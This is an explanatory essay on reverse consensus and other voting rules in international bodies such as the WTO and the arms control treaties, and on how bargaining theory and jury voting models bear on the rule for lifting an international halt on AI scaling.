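# Reverse consensus rules and the lifting of a halt on AI scaling

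## What a reverse consensus rule is

A reverse consensus rule is a way for a group of states to make decisions in which a recommendation from a panel, commission or agency takes effect unless every member agrees to overturn it. Trade lawyers also call it negative consensus. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the main global trade agreements, has adopted its dispute rulings this way since 1995. Many other international bodies use positive consensus, under which nothing passes if any member present formally objects. The choice between the two rules may soon matter for artificial intelligence (AI) as well. If governments agreed to stop training ever larger AI systems, they would also have to agree on how the stop ends, and a rule borrowed from the WTO is one candidate.

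For example, in 2002 the United States put extra tariffs on imported steel. The European Communities and several other governments complained, and in 2003 the WTO's adjudicators found that the tariffs broke trade rules. The United States disagreed, and under positive consensus it could have blocked the ruling by objecting at the meeting that was due to adopt it. Losing governments had that veto under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. *Arrested norm development*, an article on the WTO's dispute system, recounts that the European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that this might seem "illogical". Under reverse consensus, an American objection had no effect by itself. To block the ruling, the United States would have had to persuade every government at the meeting to reject it, including the European Communities, which had just won.

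### Absent and silent members

To compare such rules, it helps to distinguish the default, which is the outcome if the members take no decision, from the override, which is the vote that sets the default aside. In the steel case, the default was that the ruling took effect, and the override was a consensus to reject it.

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the members have decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. No member has to vote yes, and an absent member cannot block the decision. Consensus is therefore a weaker requirement than unanimity, which requires every member to vote yes.

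The loose phrase "unless all members agree" can describe different tests. It could mean that a measure stands unless there is a consensus against it, or that it stands until every state votes to lift it. Suppose ten states belong to a body, and seven attend a meeting about ending a measure that is in force by default. Six speak in favour of ending it and the seventh says nothing. Under the first test, the measure ends, because nobody in the room objected. Under the second, it stays, because only six of the ten members voted to end it. Drafters can also require unanimity among the members present and voting, in which case the six votes would be enough.

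Consensus and unanimity also differ in which governments have to act. If consensus is enough to override the default, a state that wants to keep the default has to attend and object each time the matter comes up for decision. If the override requires unanimity, that state doesn't need to attend, and neither does a state with no opinion, because silence blocks the override just as opposition does.

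Large memberships commonly include some governments that don't respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its 193 parties to give inspectors certain practical information in advance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention. According to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 parties had not yet named the points of entry that inspectors should use, and 107 had supplied no record of the radio frequencies available to them. Turnout would presumably be much better in a vote on something states cared about, but a unanimity requirement fails if even one government doesn't answer.

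The silence procedure is a separate device from reverse consensus, though people easily confuse the two. NATO, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) all use it, often for texts that do not seem worth a meeting. The chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft passes if nobody objects in time. In the OSCE, one written objection or proposed amendment "breaks the silence", and the draft fails. Both procedures treat silence as assent, but the silence procedure lets any one member block a proposal, just as positive consensus does. Under reverse consensus, a proposal stands if even one member objects to overriding it.

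### The five parts of a rule

Rules called "reverse consensus" can work differently depending on who makes the recommendation, what the default is, how many votes override it, who may not vote, and how long the default lasts.

At the WTO, the recommendation comes from a panel, normally of three people who serve in their own capacity and whom governments may not instruct. A party can appeal to a standing Appellate Body on points of law. WTO members can almost never reject a report, so the people who write it in effect decide the case. The choice of panelists therefore matters more than it would under positive consensus, where members can easily reject a report and its writers are only advisers. It also matters who can take the step that brings the default into force. At the WTO, one complaining government can start a case, and a panel is set up unless there is a consensus against it.

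The WTO adopts the report by default, and only a consensus against adoption can override this. All members, including both parties to the dispute, can take full part in the decision, so the winner can secure adoption by objecting on its own. If the rule excluded the two parties, as some rules do, the winner would need at least one other member to object on its behalf.

A trade ruling differs most from a standing ban on an activity in how long the override rule applies. WTO members have 60 days from circulation to reject a panel report that nobody has appealed, and 30 days to reject an Appellate Body report. After that, they may still discuss whether the loser has complied, but they hold no later vote on whether to lift the ruling. With a ban, the question of ending it can come back every year, and the override rule governs each attempt.

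The number of votes needed for an override determines which groups can block which decisions. The table assumes a body of 100 members who all attend and all take a side. Under reverse qualified majority, a recommendation stands unless a set supermajority, here three quarters of the members, rejects it.

| Rule | Members needed to block a recommendation | Members needed to secure it |
|---|---|---|
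| Positive consensus | 1 | 100 |
| Simple majority | 50 | 51 |
| Reverse qualified majority (three quarters) | 75 | 26 |
| Reverse consensus | 100 | 1 |

The two figures in each row add up to 101. In general, if an override takes *k* votes out of *n*, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can keep the default in place by refusing to join. Every rule in the table therefore lets some group of members block an override. Switching from positive to reverse consensus moves the veto from members that dislike the recommendation to members that like it, and any member with a veto may ask for something in return for giving it up.

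In real meetings members can also abstain, which the table leaves out. When the rule counts votes as a share of all members, an abstention favours the default, whatever the default is. Two arms control treaties show how much this can affect the outcome.

### The same request under two treaties

Both treaties let one state demand that international inspectors visit another state's territory. Their drafters set the default in opposite directions.

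Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's 41 member states vote against it within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request. The Council may refuse only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and its deliberations may not delay the inspectors. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision.

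Stopping the inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, which rounds up to 31 votes, so 11 members can prevent that by voting for the inspection or by doing nothing. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, excluding them leaves 39 voters. The threshold is still a share of "all its members", which on a plain reading means 31 votes. The inspection is then a little harder to stop, because nine states are enough to prevent it.

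The second treaty bans all nuclear test explosions. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, publishes the text as *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022). An on-site inspection needs at least 30 affirmative votes from the 51-member Executive Council within 96 hours of the request, or preparations stop. The two states concerned may join the discussion but not vote. This means 22 members can prevent an inspection by voting no or not voting, or 20 if both states concerned have seats on the council.

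If 15 Council members support a request for an inspection, 15 oppose it, and the rest take no position, the inspection goes ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the test ban rule.

The test ban treaty's default changes from one stage to the next, however. The inspection team must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection then continues unless 26 of the Council's 51 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, again needs 26 votes in favour, as does an extension beyond the initial 60 days. If the inspectors recommend stopping after the Council has let the inspection continue, they stop unless two thirds of the Council, 34 members, vote to reject that advice. The negotiators evidently saw no need for a single default, and made an inspection hard to begin, easier to continue, and easiest to end when the inspectors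 think the work is done.

Neither inspection rule has ever been applied to a real case. The OPCW reported in July 2025 that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. In the convention's first five years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, which Iran denied, but never asked for an inspection. States have instead asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions, which it has run in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere. In March 2026 France and other parties made a request for clarification, a milder procedure in the same Article IX. The request appears in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

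It is unclear why no government has requested an inspection in 28 years. The threat of an inspection that is nearly impossible to stop may have deterred some cheating. It is just as possible that governments dislike making a formal accusation or fear being inspected in return. Either way, a default that strongly favours action takes effect only when someone makes a request, and under this treaty only a government can make one.

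The test ban rule has never operated because the treaty is still not in force, about three decades after it opened for signature in September 1996. It enters into force only after every state listed in its second annex has ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. That condition is itself a unanimity rule with "no treaty" as the default, so any listed state can keep the whole agreement from starting by doing nothing.

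### Scaling, compute thresholds and the question about AI

Scaling means training AI systems with more computation than before. Developers count that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a level of total computation set by a law or treaty. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations per second would reach that figure in about twelve days. A threshold does not forbid anything by itself, but a halt is a binding stop on training above one. Under a halt, existing systems can keep running and training below the threshold can continue.

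Suppose states have joined an agreement under which a halt on AI scaling takes effect when a technical agency recommends it. Should the halt stand until every member state votes to lift it, and which states would gain or lose bargaining power under such a rule?

Under this rule, the agency makes the recommendation, the halt is the default, an override requires a yes vote from every member, no member loses its vote, and the halt has no expiry date. Drafters could change any of these five parts without changing the others. For instance, they could let three quarters of the members lift the halt, or have it lapse after a year unless the agency renews its advice.

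The proposal is also stricter than the WTO rule it borrows from. A WTO member that wants a ruling to stand must attend and object, while a state that wanted the halt to continue could stay away from the vote. WTO members have one short period in which to reject a ruling, whereas members of an AI agreement could try to lift the halt repeatedly but would need every vote each time. Finally, a trade dispute has a winner with an obvious reason to defend the ruling. A halt would bind all members, and a state might keep it in force because it feared the technology, was behind in developing it, or wanted something else in return for its vote.

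## Bargaining theory: how the default moves power

The more a state likes the default, which is what happens if the talks fail, the more it can demand for its vote. A state that dislikes the default will concede a lot to avoid it. Economists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in budgeting and legislatures. Much of their work applies to a halt on scaling, but one well-known result reverses when the default is a ban.

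### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which officials propose a budget and residents accept or reject it by majority vote but cannot amend it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's amount. The officials, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, want to spend as much as possible and know what each voter would accept.

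In this model, a worse default helps the officials. Suppose a highway department wants to replace a bridge and the default is to keep the old one. If the old bridge is in good condition, a majority will reject any expensive replacement. If it is nearly useless, a majority will approve a very expensive one, even when every voter would have preferred to spend less. Romer and Rosenthal used this to criticise "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress, under which lawmakers would review programmes from a starting point of zero. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but where most lawmakers could not accept losing a programme entirely, a default of zero might help the agency running it get more money.

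The same reasoning applies to states choosing a limit on scaling. Suppose there are five states and the possible limits run from 1 (a halt) to 5 (no limit). State 1 prefers a limit of 1, state 2 prefers 2, and so on, and each state likes a limit less the further it is from its favourite. Only state 3 may make a proposal, and an indifferent state votes yes, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The table shows the limit the states end up with.

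| Default | Override needs 3 of 5 votes | Override needs 4 of 5 votes | Override needs all 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (halt) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 (no limit) | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Under simple majority, state 3 gets what it wants from any default. If the default is a halt, states 4 and 5 vote with state 3 to loosen it, and if the default is no limit, states 1 and 2 vote with state 3 to impose one. Under unanimity, state 1 blocks any loosening and state 5 blocks any tightening, so the default always stays in place. The default therefore matters most when the override threshold is highest.

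In the four-vote column, a default of 1 leads to a limit of 3, but a default of 2 stays at 2, so the stricter default produces the looser result. State 2 considers a full halt just as bad as a limit of 3, and will vote for state 3's proposal to end the halt. When the default is 2, state 2 has what it wants and votes no.

This effect is larger if the proposing state wants no limit. Suppose only state 5 can propose, and three votes are enough to pass a proposal. If the default is 2, state 5 can get a limit of 4, because state 3 finds 2 and 4 equally bad. If the default is a halt, it can get 5 for the same reason. So if overrides are easy, a cautious state might do better with a moderate limit as the default than with a halt. It would also need to watch who drafts the terms for resuming. The drafter has much less power under unanimity, as long as at least one state prefers the halt to anything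 else.

Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote with no trading between voters. But governments can offer each other things in return for votes, which changes the effect of the default.

### Paying for a vote

In a simple example with two states, resuming scaling is worth 100 to the leading state and −20 to the cautious state, perhaps because the cautious state expects accidents or a loss of military security. A continuing halt with no payments is worth zero to each. Both states must agree to change the default.

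If scaling is the default, the leader keeps scaling and gains 100, while the cautious state loses 20. The cautious state would pay up to 20 to stop the scaling, but the leader would want at least 100, so they make no deal.

If a halt is the default, the leader needs the cautious state's vote. Any payment between 20 and 100 would leave both better off than the halt. Economists often predict the payment using the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the default. With a payment of *p*, the leader gains 100 − *p* and the cautious state gains *p* − 20. The product is largest when *p* is 60, which gives each state a net gain of 40.

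In both cases, scaling goes ahead and the total gain is 80. The halt changes only how the gain is divided, moving 60 from the leader to the cautious state.

If the cautious state's cost rises from 20 to 150 and a halt is the default, the two states can't agree to resume scaling, because the cautious state would need at least 150 and the leader would pay at most 100. If scaling is the default, the cautious state can pay the leader to stop. The leader would accept anything above 100 and the cautious state would pay anything below 150, so they settle on 125.

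| Default | Resuming costs the cautious state 20 | Resuming costs the cautious state 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Scaling continues. Leader 100, cautious state −20 | The cautious state pays 125 and scaling stops. Leader 125, cautious state −125 |
| Halt | The leader pays 60 and scaling resumes. Each gets 40 | The halt continues. Each gets 0 |

In each column, the states do the same thing whatever the default, but the default determines who pays. Economists call this the Coase theorem, and it holds only if bargaining is easy. If it were, the choice of default would be about fairness and bargaining power and would have little to do with safety.

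The leader could also compensate the cautious state with safeguards instead of cash. Suppose the leader could spend 10 on safeguards that removed the cautious state's whole cost of 20. The total gain would rise from 80 to 90, and each state could net 45. A cautious state might therefore use its veto to ask for inspections or safety measures, which could leave both states better off than a cash payment would.

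### When states cannot pay each other

Payments between governments are hard to arrange. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, note that a state may refuse to pay once it has the vote it wanted, and no court can force it to. States that favour a proposal also have a reason to vote against it in the hope of being compensated. Maggi and Morelli add that the European Union has increasingly used transfers between its members, while WTO members hardly ever have.

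Even honest governments may be unable to pay enough. In the example where scaling costs the cautious state 150, that state has to offer more than 100 to stop the scaling. If it can raise only 90, the scaling continues, although the harm is larger than the benefit. The leader could have a similar problem if a halt cut off the revenue it needed to pay for votes.

Rivalry can also rule out a deal. In the example with a cost of 20, the states have a gain of 80 to divide. If each state minds a unit of gain for its rival more than it values a unit for itself, no division satisfies both. An equal split gives each state 40, but each minds the other's 40 more than it enjoys its own, and an unequal split is even worse for the state with less. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026), a game-theory preprint, finds more generally that when members care about each other's payoffs, whether out of friendship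 or enmity, unanimity can block a change that would benefit everyone, and majority voting may let it pass. This seems relevant to AI, where one state may fear another's gain in capability.

If payments fail for any of these reasons, the default determines what the states do as well as who gains. When the cautious state would lose 20 from resuming, a default of halting keeps the halt in place, and the two states miss a joint gain of 80. When it would lose 150, a default of scaling lets scaling continue, and they suffer a joint loss of 50. Neither default is better in both cases, so the choice depends on which case is more likely and how bad each mistake would be.

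### Holdouts

The cautious state loses from resumed scaling, but a unanimity rule also gives a vote to states that lose nothing. If a third state doesn't care whether scaling resumes, its vote is still as necessary as the others', so under the Nash solution the three states share the gain of 80 equally and each nets 26.7. The leader pays 46.7 to the cautious state and 26.7 to the indifferent one.

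With 20 voters, 18 of them indifferent, each state nets 4. The leader pays 24 to the cautious state and a total of 72 to the indifferent states, and keeps 4 of the 100 that resuming is worth to it.

| Voters | Leader nets | Cautious state nets | Indifferent states net in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 72 |

This holdout problem hurts the cautious state as much as the leader, since the net gain of each falls from 40 to 4. A state that genuinely fears scaling therefore has a reason to oppose giving a veto to states with no stake in the matter.

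The equal split assumes that all 20 states negotiate together. If the leader has to buy votes one at a time, it can do worse. Suppose there are three states and the leader first pays the cautious state 60. The leader can't recover that money, so it and the indifferent state now bargain over the full 100. The indifferent state gets 50, and the leader has paid a total of 110 for something worth 100. A leader that foresaw this would offer the cautious state less, or would insist that no payment is due until all the votes are in. Each voter also has a reason to delay so that it can be the last to sign.

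A lower threshold removes most of this problem. If 15 of the 20 votes are enough, the leader needs its own vote and those of 14 of the 18 indifferent states. If one of them asks for too much, the leader can turn to another, so it could end up offering close to nothing for each vote unless the indifferent states act as a group. However, the leader no longer needs the cautious state's vote either, so scaling could resume without any compensation for that state, which would again lose 20.

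Drafters who want to protect cautious states without inviting holdouts would have to tell the two apart, for instance by giving a veto only to states that can show a particular risk. That would be hard, because any state that wanted payment could claim to be afraid.

### Exit

The leader could also exit, either by lawfully withdrawing from the agreement or by openly refusing to follow it. Suppose exit is worth 30 to the leader, well below 100 because other states might respond with sanctions or cut off its supply of chips.

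The leader will not accept a deal that leaves it with less than 30, so the other states can extract at most 70 between them. The option to exit helps the leader more when there are more holdouts. With two states it makes no difference, because the leader nets 40 anyway. With three, the leader keeps 30 instead of 26.7. The other two cover the cautious state's cost of 20 out of their 70 and share the remaining 50, or 25 each. With 20 voters, the leader keeps 30 instead of 4, and the other 19 net about 2.6 each.

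These figures assume that if the states disagree, the halt continues while they keep talking. If the talks could collapse and the leader would then leave, its position is even stronger. In the two-state case, a collapse would give the leader 30 and the cautious state −20, for a joint total of 10. A deal produces 80, and the states split the gain of 70 equally, which leaves the leader with 65 and the cautious state with 15. The leader's payment to the cautious state drops from 60 to 35.

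Penalties for exit have the opposite effect. If sanctions reduced the value of exit to zero, the leader would be less likely to leave, but the other states could demand more for their votes. Drafters therefore can't choose the voting rule and the exit clause separately.

If everybody knew what exit was worth to the leader, the leader would never exit in these examples, because the others would always offer a deal it preferred. But the leader probably knows far more than the others about how well it could manage alone. Suppose the cautious state can make one final demand, and believes there is a 70% chance that exit is worth 30 to the leader and a 30% chance that it is worth 60. If the cautious state demands 40, the leader accepts in either case, and the state nets 20 after subtracting its cost of 20. If it demands 70, it nets 50 when the leader accepts, but loses 20 when the leader walks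 out and resumes scaling. Demanding 70 therefore gives it a higher average payoff, 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 = 29, despite the 30% chance that the leader will leave.

Both states would then have preferred a payment of, say, 30. The leader could announce that its exit is worth 60, but a leader whose exit was worth only 30 would say the same, so the cautious state has little reason to believe it. If more voters each made their own demands without knowing what the leader can afford, this kind of failure would presumably be more common.

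### Voting rules that need no enforcement

States can always exit because there is no world government to force them to obey a vote. Maggi and Morelli used this fact to explain why so many international bodies require unanimity, and published the final version of their model in the *American Economic Review* in 2006.

In the model, the members of an organisation repeatedly vote on whether to take a joint action, such as changing a common tariff. The action works only if every member takes part. Before each vote, each member privately learns whether the action would benefit or harm it, but does not yet know how later actions would affect it.

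For example, suppose an organisation has ten members, and each joint action gives every supporter a net gain of 4 and every opponent a net loss of 5. With six supporters, the total gain is 24 and the total loss is 20, so acting is worthwhile overall. With five, the loss of 25 exceeds the gain of 20. If a court could enforce decisions, the best rule would be to act whenever at least six members vote yes.

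Without a court, an outvoted member has to choose between losing 5 now and refusing to take part, which could end cooperation for good. It complies only if

5 ≤ *U* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

where *U* is the average gain per member from each future decision and *δ*, the discount factor, is the weight that members give to the next decision compared with the current one. If *U* is 1, then *δ* has to be at least 5/6. Governments that expect to lose office soon, or organisations that rarely make decisions, may fall below that level.

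Requiring a supermajority of nine votes instead of six does not make an outvoted member less tempted to refuse, because refusing still saves it 5. Unanimity removes the temptation, since the group acts only when every member wants to. In Maggi and Morelli's model, the best workable rule is therefore either the six-vote rule or unanimity. Maggi and Morelli also find that members may do best to use unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for technical ones, because the temptation to defect grows with the stakes.

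This supports a unanimity rule for lifting a halt on AI scaling less clearly than the extremely high stakes might suggest, because the model assumes a different default. In the model, the default is that nobody does anything, and a member that dislikes a proposal can bring about that default alone by not taking part. A halt is itself a joint action, since it requires every state to hold back, including those that want to scale.

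Suppose the ten members have a halt in force, and that each supporter gains 4 from it every year while each opponent loses 5. If all ten had to vote to continue it, no state would be bound against its will, and the agreement would enforce itself as Maggi and Morelli describe. If all ten have to vote to lift it, the halt continues as long as a single state wants it, so in the model's terms one yes vote is enough for the joint action. With one supporter and nine opponents, the supporter gains 4 a year, and the opponents together lose 45 and have to accept the halt every year.

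Under the one-vote rule, members are as tempted to defect as under the six-vote rule, but membership is worth less because the group will sometimes keep halts that do more harm than good. The one-vote rule therefore breaks down more easily. So the argument for unanimity supports requiring it to start or renew a halt, but counts against requiring it to lift one.

Two further features of a halt make enforcement harder than in the model. Maggi and Morelli suggest that members could expel a state that defects and so deny it the benefits of cooperation. But expelling a state from a halt frees it to scale, which is what it wanted, so the members would need another penalty, such as ending trade in chips. A state that scales in secret may also still enjoy the safety created by other states' restraint, whereas a defector in the main version of the model gets no benefit because the action fails without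 it.

Tight control of the supply of advanced chips might make it possible to hold unwilling states to a halt. That would weaken this objection to a unanimity rule, but it would not give states a reason to adopt one. In Maggi and Morelli's model, the best rule is usually some kind of majority if members can enforce decisions.

The model's least realistic assumption for AI is that members don't know which side they will be on. Governments already have a fair idea of who leads in AI. Maggi and Morelli did not work out this case, but they guessed that the best rule might give a veto to powerful members, meaning those with the least to lose if the organisation broke up. Applied to a halt, this would let the leading states veto continuing it, whereas the proposed rule would let any state, however small, veto lifting it.

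### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Under a lasting halt, members would vote with later votes in mind. If they lift the halt this year, scaling may become the default next year, and if they keep it, they will face the same vote again.

*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models two players who choose between two policies in every period. Each player's preference shifts as conditions change, but one player always leans further towards one of the policies than the other player does. The current policy stays unless both vote to change it, and each period's policy becomes the default for the next. The players cannot pay each other.

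Each player's vote then depends on both the policy it wants now and the default it wants later. Suppose there is no halt, and the leading state thinks a one-year pause would be worth 10 to it because of a recent accident. It also thinks there is an even chance that next year it will want to resume, at a value of 100, and that a cautious state will refuse. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the gain of 10, so it votes against a pause it believes is justified. A cautious state may likewise refuse to end a halt it no longer thinks necessary, because it may not be able to bring the halt back.

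This behaviour reinforces itself, because if each side expects the other to defend its favourite default stubbornly, a default will last longer and having the right one becomes more important. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical examples, the players' preferences conflict 34% of the time, but their votes conflict 77% of the time. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that sufficiently patient players can reach complete gridlock even when their preferences are almost identical.

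Another of their examples comes close to a rule that makes a halt easy to start and hard to end. Three players choose between policies L and R, and the player in the middle leans towards L on average. Under simple majority, they end up with L 69% of the time. If two votes are still enough to move from L to R but moving back takes all three, the share of time spent in L falls to 55% when the players vote without thinking ahead, but rises to 99.96% when they do think ahead. This is because the middle player knows that R would be very hard to leave, and almost never agrees to enter it.

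If R is a halt, making it nearly impossible to lift could mean that states almost never start one. The exact figure depends on the preferences Dziuda and Loeper chose for the example, and payments would weaken the effect, since the middle player could later buy its way out. The proposed AI rule also differs because an agency starts the halt without a vote by states. Governments that feared being trapped could still refuse to join the agreement or press the agency not to recommend a halt. A cautious state, though, might be more willing to lift a halt if it knew the agency could quickly bring it back.

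Simple majority avoids the problem in this model because the same middle player decides in both directions and doesn't need to protect its future position. Under rules that require more than a simple majority, Loeper and Dziuda (2014) find in *Voting Rules in a Changing Environment* that members favour whichever policy makes their own vote more likely to be decisive later. *The optimal majority with an endogenous status quo* uses a different bargaining model. In the kind of stable equilibrium it studies, whenever changing a policy takes more than half the votes, the first policy proposed is never defeated afterwards, so it matters a great deal who proposes first.

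Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is to stop each decision from setting the next default. A sunset clause does this by ending a measure on a fixed date unless members renew it. If today's vote can't change next year's default, members have no strategic reason to misrepresent what they want and can vote on current conditions. The United Kingdom's income tax works this way, lapsing unless Parliament votes for it again each year. However, in some of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, conditions change rarely but drastically, and letting the last decision stand works slightly better than returning to the same policy every time.

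A sunset clause would also shift bargaining power. If a halt lapsed after a year unless every state renewed it, scaling would become the default again. In the two-state example with a cost of 20, the leader would again keep 100 and the cautious state would again lose 20. Even if all states agreed that a fixed default would make their votes more honest, they might not agree on which default to fix. Dziuda and Loeper expect that negotiations over such clauses could become polarised in the same way as the votes.

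## Voting models and experiments: mistaken halts and mistaken releases

The bargaining examples assumed that each state knew what it would lose from resumed scaling. But governments that want the same thing may still disagree about whether scaling is safe. A vote on lifting a halt can therefore go wrong in two ways. The members may lift a halt that is still necessary (a mistaken release) or keep one that has become unnecessary (a mistaken halt). Requiring more votes to lift a halt should make mistaken releases rarer and mistaken halts more common.

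### Ten voters

Suppose ten states vote on whether to lift the halt, each using its own evidence. Each votes to lift it with probability 0.9 if scaling is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. The states' errors are independent.

Under unanimity, the chance of a mistaken release is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. The chance of lifting the halt when scaling is safe is 0.9 to the tenth power, or only 35%.

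| Votes needed to lift | Halt ends when scaling is unsafe | Halt ends when scaling is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.16% | 93.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.014% | 73.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.0006% | 34.9% |

The case for unanimity depends on how much worse a mistaken release would be than a mistaken halt. If scaling is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, unanimity beats the seven-vote rule only if a mistaken release is more than 60 times as bad as a mistaken halt. It beats the nine-vote rule only if a mistaken release is more than 2,800 times as bad. Someone who thinks a mistaken release could kill everyone might judge it to be even that much worse, especially since a mistaken halt may last only until the next vote.

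Larger memberships make unanimity much harder to defend. With 50 voters, a unanimity rule lifts an unnecessary halt about 0.5% of the time. If the states voted once a year on fresh evidence, they would take about 194 years on average to lift it. A rule requiring 35 of the 50 votes would produce the right decision more than 99.9% of the time, whether or not the halt was necessary. Unanimity would end an unnecessary halt 90% of the time only if each state recognised safe scaling 99.8% of the time.

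A single state that always votes no, perhaps because it is holding out for payment, reduces the 35% to zero. Under the seven-vote rule, the other nine states would still lift an unnecessary halt 95% of the time.

Repeated voting somewhat strengthens the case for unanimity. With ten states and a yearly vote on fresh evidence, a unanimity rule would end an unnecessary halt within five years 88% of the time. If members called a vote every month under the seven-vote rule, the chance of at least one mistaken release within a year would be 12%. Drafters who choose a lower threshold may therefore want to limit how often members can vote.

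### Shared evidence

The states' errors would probably be correlated, because governments would read the same agency reports and depend on the same few evaluators. Suppose that all ten states sometimes follow a single report, and otherwise judge independently as before. Like a single state, the report recommends lifting the halt 90% of the time when scaling is safe and 30% of the time when it is unsafe.

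| Chance that all follow one report | Unanimity: mistaken release | Unanimity: correct release | 7 of 10: mistaken release | 7 of 10: correct release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0006% | 35% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 40% | 4.0% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 62% | 15.5% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 90% | 30.0% | 90.0% |

Even a 10% chance that all ten states rely on the same report raises the probability of a mistaken release under unanimity from 6 in a million to 3 in a hundred. When they all follow that report, ten votes contain no more information than one, and the threshold makes no difference. If a dangerous system could pass the one safety test every state relied on, a second, independent test would protect the members more than a higher threshold would.

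### Voting against one's own evidence

So far, each state has voted as its own evidence suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that under a unanimity rule a rational voter may vote against its own evidence. They modelled a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Acquittal is the default in their model, as the halt is here, so convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a mistaken release.

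Suppose one of the ten states has evidence that scaling is unsafe. All ten consider a mistaken halt and a mistaken release equally bad, and initially think scaling is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The state's vote matters only if the other nine all vote to lift, because otherwise the halt continues. In that case, if the nine are voting on their evidence, they must all have found that scaling is safe. Each such finding is three times as likely when scaling is safe (0.9 against 0.3), so together they multiply the odds of safety by 3^9, or 19,683. The state's own finding is seven times as likely when scaling is unsafe (0.7 against 0.1), so it divides the odds by 7. The resulting odds that scaling is safe are about 2,800 to 1, so the state should vote to lift despite its evidence.

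But if every state reasoned this way, they would all vote to lift whatever they had found, and nine yes votes would provide no evidence. In equilibrium, a state with an unfavourable finding votes to lift 69% of the time. At that rate, the other states' yes votes are just weak enough evidence to leave such a state indifferent between voting yes and no.

The halt then ends 73% of the time when scaling is safe and 8.4% of the time when it is not. Under the seven-vote rule, a state whose vote is decisive knows that the others have split six to three, and it does best to follow its own evidence. That rule therefore still ends the halt 98.7% of the time when scaling is safe and 1.1% of the time when it is not, which is better on both counts. With 50 voters, the rate of mistaken releases under unanimity rises to 9.9%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in their jury model, where unanimity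 can produce a high rate of both errors and larger juries may convict more innocent defendants.

States that feared a mistaken release more would follow their own evidence more often. If they thought it 100 times as bad as a mistaken halt, unanimity would lead to mistaken releases 0.03% of the time and correct ones 44% of the time. With the same weighting, the expected harm from errors under an eight-vote rule would still be less than half as large. A state with an unfavourable finding would always vote no only if it thought a mistaken release more than about 2,800 times as bad as a mistaken halt.

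Few governments would calculate any of this, but an official with doubts might plausibly reason, roughly, that nine other governments have looked at the evidence and would have objected if something were wrong. Having governments vote in turn wouldn't necessarily help. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the predictions also hold when voters vote one after another.

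### Talking before the vote

Real jurors and diplomats talk before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added communication and the possibility of a mistrial to the jury model. Coughlan identified general conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely, and found that unanimity then performs better than any other rule.

Talking before the formal vote helps because states can pool their findings. Suppose all ten announce theirs in a straw poll. With these probabilities, the combined evidence favours lifting the halt whenever at least seven findings are favourable. Every state can see the count and wants the right answer, so all ten vote the same way. The error rates are then the same as under a seven-vote rule, even though the treaty requires unanimity.

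Mistrials help because a jury that fails to agree has not acquitted the defendant, and another jury can hear the case. States could also vote again after a failed vote to lift a halt, but the comparison is only partial because the halt would continue in the meantime.

The straw poll works because the states agree on how much evidence is enough. Suppose instead that a cautious state wants nine favourable findings before lifting the halt, while a less cautious one would accept seven. If the less cautious state has an unfavourable finding, its report affects the decision when the true count is eight. It wants to lift at eight, so it claims that its finding was favourable, which brings the apparent count to nine. The cautious state can foresee this and will discount that report.

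Models differ on how much voters can disagree and still share information honestly. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) allowed for richer evidence than a favourable or unfavourable signal, and found that voters could share everything they knew even when they might still disagree afterwards. Feddersen, however, told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

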